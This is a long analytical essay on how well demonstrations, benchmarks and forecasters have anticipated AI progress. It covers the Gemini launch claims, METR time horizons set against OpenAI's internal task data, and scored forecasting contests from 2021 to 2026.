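At the launch, Google also advertised MMLU scores of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra and 86.4% for GPT-4 that were obtained by different methods. Gemini Ultra's score came from generating 32 answers with step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-4's came from a simple prompt with five examples. With the simple prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

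Google's video was still a reasonable guide to what would come next. OpenAI demonstrated live spoken conversation with GPT-4o in May 2024, and in December it let ChatGPT users show the model live video. Viewers who believed Google's demonstration were about a year early, and were wrong for less time than anyone who concluded that the idea itself was fake. The video itself gave very little reason to expect these features. The still images and prompts were better evidence, because they showed that the model could already interpret pictures but lacked speed and continuous video.

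In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that this badly misrepresented the facts. His site marked a problem as open if he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published rather than producing its own, and Weil deleted his post.

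The search was useful, since some of these papers were obscure and Bloom had missed them. It was evidence that models could search research literature well, which is a different skill from proving something new. Anyone who dismissed AI mathematics after this embarrassment would have been badly prepared for the new proofs of 2026.

A proof checker such as Lean would not have caught the mistake, because it checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. Only a search of earlier work, or a specialist who knows it, can show that a result is new.

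### Driverless cars

Even a genuine demonstration can lead people to expect a product much too soon. In March 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 150 miles of desert. None finished, and the best covered 7.4 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, took just under seven hours. In 2007 six vehicles completed a course with traffic and road junctions.

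Google began its own driverless car project in 2009 with leading members of the winning teams. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would have access to driverless cars within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. None of these predictions came true on time.

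Google's project, now called Waymo, opened a driverless ride service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, 15 years after Stanley's race. By spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several US cities, and it has grown since. The 2005 race was therefore a precursor, but anyone who expected a product within a few years was wrong by a decade or more.

The race showed that a car could complete a difficult route once, but a taxi service has to avoid very rare disasters. A single perfect run of 132 miles rules out only failure rates above about one in 44 miles. This limit is three divided by the length of the run, the same calculation as for a language model's repeated attempts. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per 80 million miles, so a car would have to drive about 240 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it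 was at least as safe.

The ratio between those figures is close to two million, or 21 doublings, but it is only a rough guide because they measure different kinds of failure. That improvement would take 21 years if reliability doubled every year, or about ten if it doubled every six months. The 2005 race could not show how fast reliability would improve, and it had none of the pedestrians and traffic that make city driving hard.

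The same reasoning applies to language models, though how much reliability matters depends on the task. A low success rate is useful to a mathematician, who can discard 99 bad proofs and keep the good one. A self-driving car needs to be much more reliable because a crash can't be undone.

### Reports that progress had stalled

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading developers were getting disappointing results from larger models. According to The Information, OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Many readers concluded that AI progress as a whole was stalling.

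Six weeks later, on 20 December, OpenAI announced the reasoning model o3. It scored 75.7% on ARC Prize's visual puzzles under the contest's spending limit, and 87.5% with far more computing power. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. OpenAI also reported that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had passed 2%.

These scores were a little misleading, because the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different one. It scored about 10% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's own test and at most 53% on the visual puzzles in ARC Prize's test. It still scored 147 on the ECI, ten points above o1-mini, which came out seven months earlier.

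The reports were mostly right about pretraining. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a lukewarm reception, which fits gw's account of OpenAI's long trouble with pretraining. Readers went wrong when they treated pretraining as the only source of progress. OpenAI had published o1's results two months before the reports, and the steeper trend on the ECI had already begun. The Reuters article itself described reasoning models as the new approach developers were taking.

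GPT-5 got a similar reception in August 2025. Its router failed on launch day and sent many requests to weaker models. Users also complained when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt recalls thinking that models might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. METR estimated GPT-5's at 2 hours and 17 minutes.

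A forum thread, tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), compared that result with o3's, which was 1 hour and 32 minutes. One reader thought the numbers were strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. On the reader's graph, the scenario's 80% time horizon was four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Another reader noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best model had about 75%.

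Those were fair objections to a very fast forecast, but they did not show that progress had slowed. Greenblatt calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. GPT-5 was also close to the ECI trend. On the September 2026 version of the index, a straight line through the five reasoning models that had set records before GPT-5 predicts a score of 150.5 on its release date. GPT-5 scored 150.0, which put it about two weeks behind the trend.

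The comparison on SWE-bench Verified was weaker than anyone in the thread could have known, because a score of 85% was above the test's apparent ceiling. A model could probably have reached that score only through lucky guesses or leaked answers.

Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from comparing it with o3 rather than GPT-4. Its time horizon was only 1.5 times that of o3, which had come out less than four months earlier, but Epoch AI put it at 25 times GPT-4's. Frequent releases had divided one large jump into several small ones. People who judged progress by how much the newest model surprised them would have overestimated it in early 2023 and underestimated it in 2025.

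### Benchmarks and real work

A sound test can also mislead if people treat its score as a measure of ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, considered METR's time horizon the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such extrapolations with data on how researchers at OpenAI and Google use AI agents.

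Naam converted models' ECI scores into the time horizons that METR's trend would imply. At 80% success, these horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for comparable models. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate of the internal horizon for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about nine minutes).

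OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers its researchers' use of coding agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length. The last two rows of the table come from applying METR's formula to those rates, using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints as the task length.

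| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours completed without human help | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours completed without human help | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so his figure for OpenAI is plausible. The table also supports his claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly. But the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. So whether progress on real work looks slow or fast depends on the success rate the forecaster chooses.

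The 80% horizon is the less certain of the two because it extrapolates to 15-minute tasks from a curve fitted to tasks of several hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise may not measure capability alone. If they now delegate harder tasks of the same length, the improvement is larger than it looks.

The evidence for Google is less direct. The table of contents of *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists one finding that AI research has not accelerated significantly end to end, and another that humans remain involved although some parts are becoming automated. Both findings are consistent with a short internal horizon, but neither gives a number to compare with Naam's.

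Naam's post considers three objections, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to extrapolate from. This could change the ratio, but is unlikely to bring it down to 1. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so at roughly five ECI points per doubling, the conversion would have to be off by about 25 points.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could shrink the gap between the best model and real work, but not the 33-fold gap, which is between a company's internal results and a similar model's score. Naam responds to the broader objection by saying that Anthropic has not published data of the same quality, and he criticises the company for making METR redact the strongest evidence in METR's study.

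The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes give an agent a request that nobody could complete as written, or abandon a request halfway. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were like this, the implied 80% horizon for the rest would be about 33 minutes, twice the figure in the table. That would halve Naam's ratio, but the gap would still be large.

The two kinds of horizon are also based on different people's working times. METR timed contractors who had never seen the code, while the tasks in OpenAI's data belong to researchers who know their own systems. In METR's first study, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. A difference that large could explain much of a 33-fold gap without any failure by the models.

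METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic marking. On OpenAI's internal tasks, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also highlights this weakness. Performance varied by task in Epoch AI's own office too, where models did best on well-defined coding and data analysis and worst on designing experiments and interpreting the results. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's judgement tasks, according to Newsroom America.

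Successful results can also involve human help. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. The same report found that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that needs correcting every few hours can save a researcher a lot of time, but it can't yet replace one.

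Naam is therefore right that a 26-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean a model can be left alone with 26 hours of someone's job. If the benchmark horizon were always 33 times the horizon on real work, then at METR's latest doubling time, models would reach the same horizon on real work about 18 months later. If that factor keeps growing, as Naam argues, the delay will grow too. Two months of OpenAI data, on tasks that researchers chose themselves, isn't enough to tell which is happening.

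### Checking a claimed precursor

- Work out the highest score that an honest model could get. On SWE-bench Verified, 93.9% was well above it.
- Find out whether the scored version is the one people can use, and how many versions the developer tried. Meta's second place on LMArena belonged to a model that nobody could download.
- Look for the exact inputs and the time the model took. Google's still images and written hints revealed more about Gemini than the video did.
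- Search for an earlier source of the answer, as Bloom could do at once for the Erdős problems.
- Compare the reliability shown with the reliability the product needs. Stanley's 132 miles were a very small part of what a taxi service had to prove.
- When one method stalls, check whether another is improving. In November 2024 the results for o1 were already public.
- Measure a new model against a dated trend instead of the hopes for its name. GPT-5 disappointed many people while scoring almost exactly what the trend predicted.
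- Ask how often the model succeeds on real work without help, and at more than one success rate. OpenAI's data show slow progress at 80% and fast progress at 50%.

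## How well forecasters have anticipated new models

Anticipating a new model requires recognizing a genuine precursor and then turning it into a forecast. Since 2021, several groups have recorded numerical forecasts of AI progress and later scored their accuracy. The forecasters could see the latest models and their scores, so their errors show how well people use such evidence.

### The first contests

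In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The best score on one of them, MATH, was then 6.9%. One commenter recalled that the only published attempts at MATH came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 models that did not use chain-of-thought prompting. Google published that method in January 2022.

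Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares forecasts with results on four benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but it scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters also underestimated progress in video recognition, though by less. On the fourth benchmark, which uses images altered to fool the model, they expected more progress than occurred.

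The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva, which Google announced on the day the question closed. If Google had announced it a day later, the forecast for 2022 would have looked much better. The longer forecast would still have been off by about three years, because the same forecasters had expected a score of a little over 50% by June 2025.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may partly explain their error. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected group called Samotsvety to forecast MATH scores for 2026 without that limit. It gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by then. One commenter suggested that forecasters should have looked at how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On a language test called LAMBADA, for example, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

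The next round went better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his distributions. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) rates the crowd forecasts on the site Metaculus as about as good as his. Hypermind's forecasters again did badly on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two published models would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. One contestant had declined to forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did.

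### Superforecasters and olympiad gold

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, brought together 169 people. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that later happened:

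| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. One reason may be that some superforecasters overlooked Minerva. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, they were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. They later raised their forecasts. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

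Christiano and Yudkowsky had made their own olympiad forecasts in late 2021, after their debate about sudden progress. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) restated Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts, and in it Christiano wrote that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Several commenters thought both numbers were too low, and one gave 30%.

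AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and Christiano accepted that he had lost. Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, which counts as one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because their probabilities of failure, 92% and 84%, were much closer in relative terms. One result can't settle a dispute about the whole course of AI, but Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

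Christiano had given AI only a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem. The models that reached gold in 2025 all failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, gave about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem that year. Several systems got perfect scores in July, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Cotra's forecast was much easier to make than Christiano's because the 2025 models were a strong precursor.

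### The survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Most participants with experience in AI had five years or less, and half of all participants expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. About a third answered before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. The table, based on Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, uses the starting scores after that announcement.

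| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning tasks; 1 is a human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
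| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly right about the overall pace of benchmark gains, but not about which benchmarks would improve fastest. Converting the four percentage scores into odds, or successes per failure, makes gains at different levels easier to compare. On average, the forecasters expected the odds to triple, and the odds roughly quadrupled. They also expected the odds to triple on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but the increase was only 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified and 8.5-fold on Cybench.

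Some forecasters who explained their low Cybench forecasts thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because these would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected scores to keep rising quickly towards about 90%. OpenAI's later audit suggests that a model without leaked answers could reach only about 83.6%, so the median forecast was probably higher than such a model could score.

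The survey also shows how one new model can change forecasts. Predictions of FrontierMath scores made before o3's announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. Epoch AI's writer admits to overestimating as well, expecting a score well above 50%.

Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on average, very close to the 80% expected. On revenue, the figure was only 58%. Only about a third of participants gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

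A second survey, which closed in January 2026, collected forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion in 2026. Nobody can score them fully until the year ends.

### People against trend lines

Forecasts from the 2022 tournament can be compared with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend line. Many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which favours simple rules, so this doesn't prove that a trend line would win on AI questions alone.

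More recent evidence on AI comes from LEAP, a panel of 339 experts described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The experts answer new questions every month, as do groups of superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, all three groups predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

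The typical panellist expected slightly slower progress than the longest of METR's three published doubling times implied. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, the 80% horizon would reach 3.7 hours by the end of December at the rate since 2019, 5.8 hours at the rate since 2023, and 10.9 hours at the rate since 2024. METR's rates are for the 50% horizon, so they are only a rough guide to the 80% one.

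On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for December and close to the experts'. Forecasters could have known about this precursor, because Anthropic had announced the model two weeks before the survey opened, although METR had not yet published its measurement.

The panel had made a similar mistake in late 2025 with LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports.

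The size of this apparent five-year error is uncertain because GPT-5.2 was tested on only 15 problems. It solved 5, so its true success rate could have been anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Earlier results could also have helped the forecasters. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, so between them they had solved three of the 15, or 20%. That was already higher than the experts' forecast for 2026.

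Benjamin Todd, who also takes part in LEAP, explains why his forecasts were too low in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as trivial, though on a steady trend it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. In August 2025 he predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026.

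AI Digest's readers had predicted the 40% figure months earlier. They follow AI closely and chose to take part, whereas LEAP's organisers picked experts from many fields. The accuracy of expert forecasts therefore depends a great deal on which experts make them.

Extending trend lines worked best where there were several comparable earlier results, as with the index scores that predicted Claude Fable 5 to within about two months. It helped little with MATH in 2021 or olympiad gold, where there were almost no earlier results. Trend lines can also underestimate growth. Many participants in the 2025 survey expected AI companies' revenue to grow two- or threefold, but even threefold growth from a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, short of the actual $30.4 billion.

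### Effects outside the tests

Revenue has beaten nearly every forecast. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion in July. But Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all frontier companies by December may be too high.

The 2025 survey's participants overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They expected the share of Americans who saw technology as the country's main problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about half. Some had expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public sooner. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on employment or output by now.

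Forecasts about dangerous abilities had mixed results. The 2025 participants gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, and it did. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it also did. Many had reasonably argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but a model could also reach the high level by giving substantial help to people with basic training.

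Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show a similar split between tests and practical work. In January she chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI had managed or probably managed three of the easier five, including an olympiad problem. It had arguably managed one of the harder five, producing mathematics good enough for a leading journal, but it was nowhere near managing another, organising a wedding for 100 guests.

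Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But her probabilities implied that AI would manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. The August results were quite close to that, so they are only weak evidence that she had been too cautious.

### Forecasts of dates

People have been much less accurate when asked for the year of a distant milestone. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. The date also depended on the wording, moving from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task.

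In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers answered another survey. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, and a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November, about 28 years early. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

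Forecasters have also misjudged AI's progress at forecasting. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. By July 2026, AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's test, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found professionals still slightly ahead on Metaculus questions, but their lead was well within what chance could explain.

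The best-known forecast that was too fast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, after reasoning models had appeared. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) grade their own forecast and estimate that overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. At 75% of the predicted pace, for example, an event expected 12 months after publication would happen after 16 months.

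The individual results varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score had risen by only about a fifth of the predicted amount by mid-2025. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which curve the grader uses, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error.

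In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Progress had probably sped up, but the update also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two figures are not fully comparable. It also acknowledged some clear misses. The scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but it had not, and public attention to AI was far below the prediction on the chosen measure.

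At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers by mid-2027. The scenario described the course its writers considered most likely, but their central estimates have generally been later. When they wrote it, their model's estimate for a similar milestone was December 2028, while Lifland's own was 2030, to allow for mistakes in the model. He still considers 2030 more accurate.

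### Anthropic's estimate of its lead

A company has the best evidence about its own new model, but may know little about its rivals' unreleased work. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cybersecurity skills. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had almost matched Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step exercise and outperformed it on a range of shorter hacking exercises, Axios reported.

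OpenAI's base model for GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, dated from March, so the rival model was already well advanced when Anthropic made its estimate. Outsiders who assumed that OpenAI had made no progress since its last release would have made the same mistake.

How badly Anthropic misjudged its lead depends on the test. AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and a newer version did much better. By Epoch AI's estimates for writing exploits, a rival on the trend would have needed about seven months to catch up, which is within the range Anthropic gave. But GPT-5.5 was already three months ahead of the trend, so OpenAI was only about four months behind.

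### Whether experts usually underestimate progress

Forecasters have usually anticipated how well new models would do on benchmarks since 2021. Their biggest misses came when scores started near zero and the forecast covered several years. One-year forecasts by people who followed the field closely were much more accurate, but even these people expected too much progress when scores were near a test's ceiling, as on SWE-bench Verified.

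The forecasters who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament were too hopeful about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

The misses are also less independent than they appear. Scores on MATH, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the olympiad all rose largely because models became better at long chains of reasoning, so someone who underestimated that one change would have been wrong about all four. Todd's review covers 18 months of unusually fast progress, so it was bound to favour the boldest forecasters. A review of driverless car forecasts in 2020 would have found the boldest forecasters badly wrong.

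Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. This is a useful correction for forecasts about the next year or so, but nobody has shown that it works for longer ones. A good record of predicting next year's scores is also little help in deciding whose date for human-level AI to believe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.
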